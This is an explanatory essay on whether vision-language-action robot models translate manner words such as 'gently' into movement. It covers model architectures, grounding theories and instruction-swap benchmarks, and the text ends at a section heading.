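# Do the words a robot's foundation model understands control how its body moves?

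## How a word could reach a robot's motors, and what would show that it did

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers make one by taking a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text and outputs text, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. In the instruction "put the egg in the bowl gently", "gently" is a manner word, which tells the robot how to do the task rather than which task to do. A vision-language model can define "gently" reasonably well, but a person who types this instruction to a robot wants it to grip the egg more lightly and set it down more softly. There are several steps between the typed word and the force of the grip, and the word's effect can be lost at any of them.

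Language can also reach a robot without a VLA. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which a language model only picks a target, such as a grasp point, and a conventional motion planner works out the joint movements. In such a system, "gently" affects the movement only if it becomes a planner setting. A VLA uses one network from the word to the movement, with no visible handover, so it is easy to assume that the word's meaning affects how the robot moves.

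### From the sentence to the movement

The software first cuts the instruction into short pieces called tokens, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It does the same with patches of the camera image. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same name, which has seven billion parameters and the standard layout. A vision encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a small projector maps them into the space of the word vectors, and the language model Llama 2 processes both together. Each layer mixes information between the vectors, so the vector at the position of "egg" comes to depend on what the camera shows. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal activity, and any concept of gentleness it has would be found in them.

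The model then has to output an action, which in OpenVLA is seven numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes this action as a change in the pose of the end effector, the robot's hand. Three numbers shift the hand, three turn it, and one sets the gripper. The developers took the range of each number in the training data, left out the most extreme one per cent at either end, and divided the rest into 256 bins. They then replaced the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with labels for the bins. The model therefore outputs each movement as seven tokens, like a very short sentence, and produces about six movements a second on a good consumer graphics card.

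The π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, output continuous numbers instead. For the first of them, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a vision-language model of three billion parameters and added a separate set of 300 million weights that handles only the robot's joint readings and actions. They call this the action expert. It produces an action chunk, a run of 50 future commands, by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps:

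$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here *A* is the chunk, *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished movement), *δ* is 0.1, and *o* is the observation, which consists of camera images, the instruction and joint angles. The network learns the function *v*, which gives the direction from noise towards movements like those in the recordings. The word "gently" is one small part of *o*, and it can affect the arm only by changing the output of *v*.

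A robot need not execute a whole chunk. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs 50 steps, of which the robot executes 15 or 25 before a new chunk replaces the rest. At 50 steps a second, the robot moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds based on one look at the scene, which is quite long if it needs to react to something like an egg slipping from its grip.

GR00T, NVIDIA's family of robot models, began with a similar split. In *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language module runs ten times a second and feeds an action module that outputs chunks of 16 actions, at 120 actions a second. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, instead presents the newest member, GR00T 2, as a "world action model". The journalist 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, explains that such a model, unlike an ordinary VLA, predicts the coming camera images and the robot's actions together in one network.

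Two more models put written reasoning between the instruction and the movement. DeepThinkVLA, by Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, controls robot arms and writes a short plan before each chunk. With *V* for the images, *L* for the instruction, *R* for the reasoning and *A* for the actions, its design follows the factorisation

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(A \mid V, L, R)\, P(R \mid V, L)$$

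so "gently" has two paths to the arm, one direct and one through the plan. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, writes an explanation of a manoeuvre and outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first version, and according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* the current one, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, 2.3 billion of them in the action expert.

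The last step involves no learning in most of these systems. A low-level controller receives target positions and turns them into motor commands. Ai and colleagues use a simple PD (proportional-derivative) controller, which in textbook form is

$$u = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where *u* is the motor command, *q* the present joint position and *q̇* its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target, harder the further away it is, and the second damps the motion. The constants *K* are usually fixed in advance, and no word in the instruction touches them.

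### Where "gently" can drop out

The training data come first. Black and colleagues labelled their recordings with task names and with short annotations of segments about two seconds long. Such labels are good at telling an egg from a cup. If the people operating the robots gripped equally hard whether or not a label contained "gently", then for the recorded actions

$$p(A \mid o, \text{"gently"}) = p(A \mid o)$$

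and a model that fits the data perfectly will have learned that the word makes no difference. Nothing has gone wrong in the training. The data simply contain no gentleness that goes with the word. A stronger version of this happens when the scene alone predicts the task. Ai and colleagues note that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, the trained model will often ignore the language there, and experiments that swap the instruction often find exactly that.

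Adding more text to the training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Ai and colleagues write that captioning the recordings in more detail was not enough, so they added labels for each episode's length in time steps, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. An operator can then ask for a fast, clean run by filling in these fields, but the paper lists no field for force. The human videos, of which NVIDIA used roughly 403,000 hours to train GR00T 2 according to 易, don't help much either, because ordinary video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can also leave out force. Yin and colleagues reward DeepThinkVLA for completing the task and keeping to the reasoning format, so a robot that delivered an egg intact would earn the same reward however tightly it held the egg.

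The link could next fail in the model's internal representation. The vision-language model starts with a usable concept of gentleness, but further training may erase it or leave it unconnected to the robot's movements. GR00T N1's action module takes its features from the twelfth layer of the language model, because the developers found that middle layers made inference faster and the robots more successful. The module never receives any sentence the language model might have written about eggs. In π0.7, the action expert draws on the backbone (the vision-language part), but training blocks the expert's errors from adjusting the backbone, which instead learns from a tokenised version of the actions. Both designs could still link "gently" to the hand's movements, but they make a good verbal answer weak evidence of that link.

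A word's effect also depends on the action space, the set of quantities that the model can command. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers, none of which is a force, so it can be gentle only indirectly, by approaching more slowly or closing the fingers less. How well this works depends on the controller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an egg is 44 mm wide and that a position-controlled gripper presses with 2 newtons for every millimetre by which its target falls short of that width. A target of 40 mm gives a grip of 8 newtons, and a target of 34 mm gives 20. A model that outputs fine-grained widths could choose between them. If the gripper accepts only "open" and "closed", the manufacturer sets the grip force, and the model cannot reduce it, however well it is trained.

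Alpamayo's action space consists of acceleration and curvature, so "slow down" corresponds directly to acceleration. "Slowly" translates almost as directly for a robot arm that outputs changes in position, since smaller changes per step produce slower movement. "Gently" is harder than "slowly" for mechanical reasons, regardless of whether the model understands the word.

The controller can undo what the model gets right. A PD controller pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, so if the target lies a centimetre below the bottom of the bowl, the egg hits the bowl with a force that the model didn't set. Some robots also have a planner above the VLA. GR00T 2 can work under a reasoning model that plans and checks, and π0.7 can take its next subtask from a higher-level model. If the planner turns the request into "pick up the egg", the adverb may be lost before the VLA runs. Ai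 and colleagues keep the overall task text in the prompt next to the subtask, so the adverb can still reach the VLA.

### What would count as obeying

The usual benchmark scores do not show whether a word changed how a robot moved. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, has four groups, which vary the objects, their layout, the goal, or the length of the task. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so setting a mug down softly counts the same as banging it down. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, OpenVLA averages 76.5 per cent, π0 94.2 and DeepThinkVLA 97.0.

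"Slowly" is the easy word to test. An experimenter divides the distance the hand moves in each control step by the length of the step, then compares runs with and without the word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) measures "fast" and "slow" in simulation by the displacement of the end effector. Total time is a worse measure because it also depends on how well the robot does the task. A robot that moves quickly but drops an object twice will have a long episode. The "speed" label in π0.7 is an episode length, and Ai and colleagues note that shorter episodes often contain fewer mistakes.

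Testing whether a robot acted "gently" requires measuring both the average and the peak force. Suppose the fingers hold the egg at 2 newtons during a four-second carry, except for a knock against the rim that reaches 30 newtons for a fiftieth of a second. The average is only about 2.1 newtons, but the egg may well be cracked. A steady squeeze of 10 newtons has a much lower peak and a much higher average. Sensors in the fingers or wrist can record both, and researchers have begun to measure grip forces under instructions like this one.

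No single sensor reading corresponds to "carefully". A careful person keeps clear of the glass next to the bowl, looks again before letting go, and is ready to stop. These are a distance, a pattern of checking and a reaction time, and they can vary separately. A robot can also move at half speed on a path that hits the glass. The long chunks make a robot less ready to stop, because they commit it to half a second of movement. *Alpamayo-R1* similarly criticizes the data for driving models, where written explanations include phrases like "be cautious and watch out" without specifying any driving decision. An experimenter who wants to test "carefully" has to choose the quantities beforehand, because otherwise almost any change in behaviour can be counted as care.

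These tests are all comparisons, and they need repeated runs because a π model starts each chunk of actions from fresh random noise, so two runs with identical instructions will differ. Low force on the egg counts as evidence only if the robot also finishes the job, because an arm that never moves exerts no force at all.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a robot "understands" a manner word such as "gently" may mean any of four questions, and each needs its own experiment. The answers can differ even for a single policy (the rule that turns observations into actions). Suppose a group trains a policy on recordings from twenty laboratories, only one of which used the word "gently" in its labels. That laboratory's operators gripped as hard as everyone else's, but their robot stood on the other side of the table, so its hand always came in from the left.

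| Question | Test | Result for the invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the word change anything? | Run the same scene with and without "gently" | Yes. The hand comes in 3 cm further to the left |
| Is the word's meaning decodable inside the model? | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell "gently" from "roughly" by the internal activity | Apparently. The probe is right 97 per cent of the time |
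| Does altering that representation move the body in the direction the word names? | Strengthen the "gently" pattern while the robot moves, and measure the force | No. The hand swings still further left and the grip stays at 12 newtons |
| Does the instruction produce the instructed behaviour in ordinary use? | Give the instruction with many objects and scenes, and measure the force | No. The grip averages 12.0 newtons without the word and 12.1 with it |

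The word "gently" clearly affects this robot, and a probe can detect it inside the policy, but the robot is no less likely to break the egg. The policy has learned from the robot recordings to associate "gently" with one side of the table.

The probe's 97 per cent result is especially suspect because the two instructions contain different tokens. The internal activity is bound to differ somewhere, so a classifier can tell the instructions apart by their wording without detecting any difference in meaning. A better test would be to train the probe on "gently" and "roughly" and then try it on "softly", or on "the shell is very thin". Passing that test would still show only that the information is present, and the action expert may not use it.

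Altering the activity gives better evidence of cause and effect, but it needs controls, because almost any disturbance might make an arm falter and so look slow or gentle. Häon and colleagues compare their interventions on a physical robot with strengthening randomly chosen parts of the network and with adding the word to the prompt. The comparison with the prompt helps distinguish two faults that produce the same behavior. Suppose that strengthening some other pattern in the invented policy cut the grip from 12 newtons to 6. The policy would then be capable of a soft grip, and the fault would lie in the connection between the word and that capability. If no pattern had that effect, better wording would probably not help, and the developers would have to look at the data, the action space or the controller.

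Good behaviour in ordinary use does not settle the other questions either. A programmer could write a rule that halves the gripper's closing force whenever the instruction contains the letters "gently". The robot would respond correctly to the word every time, even if its network had no concept of gentleness. This might be the best solution for a factory that handles only eggs, but if an instruction described an egg as "fragile" without using the word "gently", the rule would not apply and the robot would crush the egg.

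## What theories of grounding say about understanding a word and acting on it

A robot can be programmed to halve its gripper's force whenever an instruction contains the word "gently". The program matches the word's spelling, and only the programmer knows what it means. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term grounding for the connection between a word, or a state inside a system, and the thing it is about, and they disagree about what that connection requires. Their theories differ on whether "gently" is grounded in a model that can define the word but has never sensed a force, and on whether it is grounded in the same model after training on robot recordings.

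### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own, not just for the people who read them. He was writing about classical AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He compares such a program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to further entries, "never coming to a halt on what anything meant". People who decipher ancient scripts also work out meanings from unfamiliar symbols, but they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. A purely symbolic program has neither, and Harnad thinks its task is impossible.

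His solution begins with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system needs what he calls iconic representations, which are internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye. To call something a horse, it also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right name. Once "horse" and "stripes" have detectors like this behind them, words can do the rest:

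$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

Someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words.

"Gently" could inherit its grounding in the same way, from something like "grip & little force", but only if the model has a detector for force. A language model has none. A vision-language model could learn a detector for "slowly" from video, and perhaps one for visible signs of pressure, such as a dented tomato. But an egg looks the same under 2 newtons as under 20, until it breaks. So on Harnad's account, the model can define the most important part of "gently", how much force to use, only in terms of other words.

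Robot data would help only to the extent that they contain information about force. OpenVLA learns from camera images, which add little. The π0 model also receives joint readings, which can faintly indicate force, because fingers that stop before reaching their target are pressing on something. Training would still have to connect that signal to the word. Force sensors and labelled examples of gentle and rough grips would come closest to Harnad's account of grounding, and researchers have begun to connect words about force to readings from touch sensors.

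Harnad's theory has a gap on action. He includes manipulating objects among the human abilities that a theory of the mind must explain, but his behavioural test for meaning is whether a system can "discriminate, identify and describe" the things its symbols refer to. A robot that could feel the difference between a gentle grip and a rough one, and name each correctly, would pass this test for the word "gently" even if it always gripped objects too hard.

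### Form without meaning

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a related argument about neural language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that pairs expressions *E* with communicative intents *I*, the things that speakers want to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so in their view no quantity of text can teach a model the relation.

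Bender and Koller illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistics of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to actual sticks. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

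Later models often give sensible answers to such questions, which weakens that part of the argument. A defender could reply that current chatbots also learn from images and human feedback, so they no longer learn from form alone. The claim about what text contains also doesn't depend on whether the octopus gets caught.

In a second thought experiment, closer to robotics, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller think the request is absurd, and they take this to show that the model hasn't learned what Java means, because a system that has learned what a programming language means "knows how to execute code in that language". An instruction to a robot is a little like a program, and a model that has encountered "gently" only in text is like one that has read code but never seen it run.

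Robot recordings pair instructions with movements, so the strict form of the argument no longer applies to a VLA. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent the speaker's intent. For "gently", that depends on whether the operators gripped more lightly when the label included the word. If they didn't, the robot is still in the octopus's position for that word. It could still learn "egg" from the same recordings, since the hand does go to the egg. A robot policy could therefore acquire meaning one word at a time, and learn many nouns before any manner word.

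### Reference without a body

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates Harnad's question for neural networks, which compute with vectors. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than classical symbols, because words used in similar ways get similar vectors. But training still relates text only to other text. The paper first separates five things that researchers have called grounding. The examples for "gently" are this report's own.

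| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word to | Example for "gently" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Something in the world | Actual light touches |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of sensation and movement | A stored pattern of low pressure on the fingertips |
| Relational | Other words | "Softly", "not roughly" |
| Communicative | An understanding shared by speaker and listener | User and robot settle how light is light enough |
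| Epistemic | A store of facts | A database entry giving the safe grip force for eggs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The others, including Harnad's sensory solution, connect one representation to another without explaining how the second gets its meaning. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes, from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect "gently" to the feel of light pressure and to the motor signals that produce it, but it would only have learned to continue records of other people's contact with the world. A VLA that learns purely by imitation is in a similar position, with far poorer recordings.

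According to the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), reference requires two conditions. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Carrying information is not enough, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. A function given by selection also makes error possible. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured neurons that did so, and one that fires when there is no edge is firing in error.

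Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model can meet both conditions without a body. Its text comes from people who have handled eggs, and the causal chain from eggs to the model can be long, just as most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests how this could work. When people refer to things, they leave patterns of relations between words, and training can turn those patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. The selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, in which human raters reward accurate answers and training preserves the internal states that help produce them. A model that has never felt a force could therefore have states that are really about gentleness.

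This does not mean that it could move gently, because fine-tuning for accuracy selects states that help it say true things about gentle touch, and following an instruction requires something else. A statement is supposed to fit the world, whereas a goal is met when the world changes to fit the goal. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise it when discussing SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks a request like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They conclude that the body did not contribute to the language model's grounding, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. They contrast this with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, was given its name, say "dax", and then earned a reward for carrying out instructions such as picking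 up the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word referred to the object.

VLAs are closer to that agent than to SayCan. In a post about the final version on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that training selects at least some of a VLA's internal states because they help it choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way", and they name Physical Intelligence's π models as examples. The qualification "at least some" matters because selection favours only what success depends on. A reward for delivering an egg intact favours states that track grip force only if hard grips break enough eggs. For the word "gently" to control the grip, success in training would have to depend on that word, with a light grip counted as right when the instruction asks for one and a firm grip when it doesn't.

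The post also warns that a model's internal content may not match human concepts at all. The hypothetical policy that approached from the left whenever it read "gently" would be a simple example, because its internal state for "gently" would represent one side of the table.

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* disputes the theory, arguing that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller (a close relative of the PD controllers in robot arms) for guiding successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, the states of a fairly simple circuit refer to things too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this and keep most of their theory, because they deny that having representations amounts to understanding language. On their view, though,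 proving that a robot's states refer to gentleness would not settle whether the robot understands "gently".

### Comparing word ratings

Experiments can test some of this. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 raters) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 raters). Seven scales measured properties such as emotional tone, size and how easy a word is to picture. Six measured how much people experience a concept through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

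The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each completed the ratings four times, with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When the instructions asked how much they experienced a word through the senses or through movement, the models kept returning the reply that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

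For every scale and model, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on movement scales. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4.

They also compared how the models' and people's ratings arranged the words relative to each other, for example whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the movement scales. For the Google models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower on both the sensory and movement scales.

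Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom write about the motor side of things, so text contains little motor knowledge, or such knowledge may depend more on having a body that moves. The ratings fit both explanations, but more text about movement would help much only if the first is right.

Learning from images seems to bring a model's ratings of words closer to people's. GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2, the figure was 26 per cent. Touch is one of the scales related to vision, so a model's ratings for touch may improve without its ever touching anything. However, GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and neither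 OpenAI nor Google has published enough about training to separate their effects. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, likewise found that vision-language models produce ratings closer to human norms. Their advantage is larger for more concrete inputs, so it should be larger for "egg" than for "gently". *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* uses experiments instead of ratings. Its four studies test multimodal models with adapted experiments on embodied simulation, the hypothesis that people partly re-enact the sensations and movements a sentence describes.

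Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other on the scales for touch and for the hand and arm, the two that matter most for gripping an egg. The models in the main comparison date from 2023, and a later check with DeepSeek-V3 gave results similar to GPT-4's. So a good language model can probably predict fairly well which words people associate with their hands. But the scale measures how strongly a word is associated with the hand, not how hard the hand should press. A robot could therefore respond correctly to "gently" even if its model matched the human ratings poorly, or grip every egg at 12 newtons even if the match were perfect.

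### Does a failure to act refute understanding?

One can object to all talk of understanding in robots by arguing that anyone who understands "gently" can act gently when told to, and that this robot, which was told to and didn't, therefore doesn't understand the word. The Java example supports the first premise, since Bender and Koller treat executing code as part of knowing what code means. Everyday practice supports it too, since people soon doubt that a trainee understood "gently" if the trainee nods at the word and then slams down every tray.

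The usual reply separates competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do. A person in thick gloves may crush an egg despite knowing what a gentle touch is. People with apraxia understand a command and have the strength to carry it out but cannot produce the movement. So the first step of the objection is false as stated. Even Bender and Koller define understanding as working out the speaker's intent, and carrying out that intent is a further step. Competence and performance may not be fully separate in people, since Xu and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex also impairs the processing of action words. But that impairment falls well short of not knowing what the words mean.

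The reply can excuse any failure, because if every crushed egg counts as a lack of skill, no behaviour could ever show a lack of understanding. The person in gloves gives other evidence of understanding. They notice that they pressed too hard, can tell which of two handshakes was gentler, and loosen their grip when asked, even if not enough. Without the gloves, they stop pressing too hard. An experimenter can look for each of these signs in a robot. A robot that grips at 12 newtons with or without the word, even though its gripper can apply 6, is not much like the person in gloves.

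A good verbal definition is also weaker evidence of physical skill in a robot than in a person. A child typically hears "gently" while stroking a cat too hard, so the word and the skill develop together. A VLA learns definitions mostly from text and movements from robot recordings, so it can easily learn one without the other.

The cause of the failure therefore matters. If the gripper can only open and close, the hardware is at fault, like the glove, and the crushed egg is no evidence about the model. If the robot grips softly in other situations but never in response to the word, a narrower version of the objection succeeds, namely that the word's meaning does not guide the part of the system that moves the hand, whatever text the language part can produce about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of a composite AI system has the representations: the base model, a planning module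 or the whole loop. The same question arises for a VLA with a separate action expert. "Does the robot understand 'gently'?" may have no single answer, but experiments can determine whether the concept in the vision-language part controls the action expert.

Changing the instruction and measuring the force would show whether the robot really fails, and checking that the same gripper can hold an egg softly would rule out the glove as the cause. Touch sensors allow a test of Harnad's theory. If a robot learned "gently" with force feedback and then also loosened its grip for "softly", a word missing from its robot training, the grounding would have spread through language, as it does from "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra". Probes that find a word's meaning inside a robot policy bear on the information condition in Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, and changing the policy's internal state bears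 more on that state's function. The two philosophers want a theory of content to help predict the results of such changes. The selection condition concerns the past, so the best test would be to train two copies of a policy, reward only one for matching its grip to the word, and compare what develops inside each.

Word ratings and fluent explanations cannot show whether a robot's hand will move as a word requires. No experiment would persuade Wolfgang Stegemann, another commenter on the Brains Blog post, that a robot understands, because he holds that understanding is something "no causal description exhausts". He compares AI models to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without understanding it. On his view, a robot that handled ten thousand eggs perfectly on request would still understand no more than the thermometer does.

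## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

A robot that puts an egg in a bowl when told to may be following the instruction, or it may do the same thing whenever it sees an egg and a bowl. An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish these explanations, so experimenters use an instruction swap, in which they keep the scene and the robot's starting position the same but ask for something else. Most published swaps change the object or the destination, which is an easier test than adding an adverb such as "gently". If the robot still reaches for the egg when asked for the cup, it is unlikely to do better with an adverb.

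### How a scene can replace an instruction

Let *v* be the camera view, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. The conditional entropy *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known. It sets a ceiling on how much the actions and the instructions can have to do with each other beyond what the scene already explains:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

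Suppose a laboratory records 100 runs at a table with an egg and a bowl, always with the instruction "put the egg in the bowl", and another 100 at a table with a cup and a shelf, always with "put the cup on the shelf". The two instructions are equally common, so guessing which one was given without seeing the table is like guessing a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Each table appears with only one instruction, so seeing the table removes that uncertainty and *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) = 0. A policy *p*(*a* | *v*) that ignores the instruction can therefore fit these recordings as well as *p*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*), and it will score as well in tests at the same two tables.

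Now suppose the laboratory puts everything on one table and records 90 runs with the egg and 10 with the cup. The entropy rises to about 0.47 bits. A policy that always moves the egg succeeds in 90 per cent of tests drawn from the same mixture, but it fails whenever the instruction is to move the cup.

The inequality describes the recordings, not the model. A policy that uses the instruction and one that doesn't fit the data from the two separate tables equally well. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn and on what the model had already learned.

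LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which many VLAs score above 90 per cent, is a lot like the two tables. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the benchmark's test tasks repeat the instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals of the training tasks, and that the only difference is a slight shift in the objects' starting positions.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA with the instructions hidden. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts at 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, while the same kind of model trained with instructions reached 47.8 per cent. When they repeated the experiment on LIBERO, the model without instructions did well on three of the four groups of tasks and failed on the fourth.

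In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these errors comparable, although the first is more than 50 per cent higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one trained with them succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time. The visual cues that the first model had used in place of the instruction did not carry over to the new scenes.

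A model trained without instructions shows what the data allow, but not how an ordinary VLA behaves. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took models already trained with instructions and removed the instruction at test time. The models include OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and π0.5, the successor to π0. With their instructions, all the models in the table score between 85 and 99 per cent on every group.

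| LIBERO group | Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

Each group has ten tasks. In the Goal group, all ten share one scene, and three of the four models score about as well as they would if they did the same task every time. The other three groups mostly pair each scene with one task, so the scene is often enough to identify the task.

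The π0 model's performance drops sharply on every group when the instruction is empty. This could mean that the model relies on the instruction, or that an empty instruction disrupts the model because its training may never have included one. Asking for a different task helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movement. It also made that movement when they swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, and when they removed the bottle, leaving nothing to grasp. These are single examples, and carrying on with the usual task might be a sensible response to nonsense, though that is a weaker explanation for grasping when no object is there. In their full benchmark, scores above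 90 per cent fell almost to zero when objects moved or the task changed a little, though π0.5 scored 38 per cent on the Goal group with moved objects. Moving an object tests vision more than language, so much of this drop is evidence of memorised movements, regardless of how the model interpreted the words.

A fairer test is to ask the robot for a different task that is possible in the same scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 such tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Some involve objects that were only in the background during training, some involve objects the model had not seen in training on LIBERO, and some are longer tasks. The researchers measured how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, how often the robot finished the task, and how often it did the old training task instead.

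In these tests, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of attempts and the object from the old task in 65.6 per cent. It completed the new task in 13.2 per cent of attempts and the old one in 60.9 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of attempts. π0 did so in 28.8 per cent, and it too mostly reached for the old object. The steep drop in π0's performance without instructions therefore doesn't show that it obeyed them.

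Fang and colleagues then removed the old task's object from the 15 background-object scenes and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over the three models, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and success rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The models evidently had some of the skill they needed. But part of the gain may have come from having one fewer object on the table, since a robot that grabs objects at random would then pick the right one more often.

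Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, grouped the failures by which part of the instruction they had changed. They added 59 tasks to LIBERO's original 40, kept each scene identical, and gave π0.5 twenty attempts at each task. Its success rate fell from 93.8 per cent on the original tasks to 21.4 per cent on the new ones. The rate was 29.3 per cent when the instruction named a different object and 11.0 per cent when it identified another object of the same kind by its position. When only the destination changed, such as from the plate to the stove, π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts.

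Hou and Zhao checked that each task was physically possible, but that doesn't show that this policy had learned the movement. Their score also counts only completed tasks, so a robot that reached for the right ramekin and dropped it scored the same as one that went for the wrong bowl. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the 260 failures, because the object and the type of action had not changed and the same model scores 97 per cent on the original Goal tasks, which include putting a bowl on the stove.

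Newer benchmarks have tighter controls. *CogACT2* (2026) describes one in which the first camera images are pixel-identical but the instruction varies, for example between pressing a stapler and lifting it. This is closer to changing a manner word than to changing the object, because the hand goes to the same place and only its action there differs. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) presents another benchmark, RoboTwin-IF, built from pairs of instructions that differ in exactly one respect. The reverse experiment keeps the instruction and changes the image. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that, in 100 cases where the instruction gave a direction to move, replacing the image with another from the same scene disrupted the policy's response to the words.

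### When in a task the words matter

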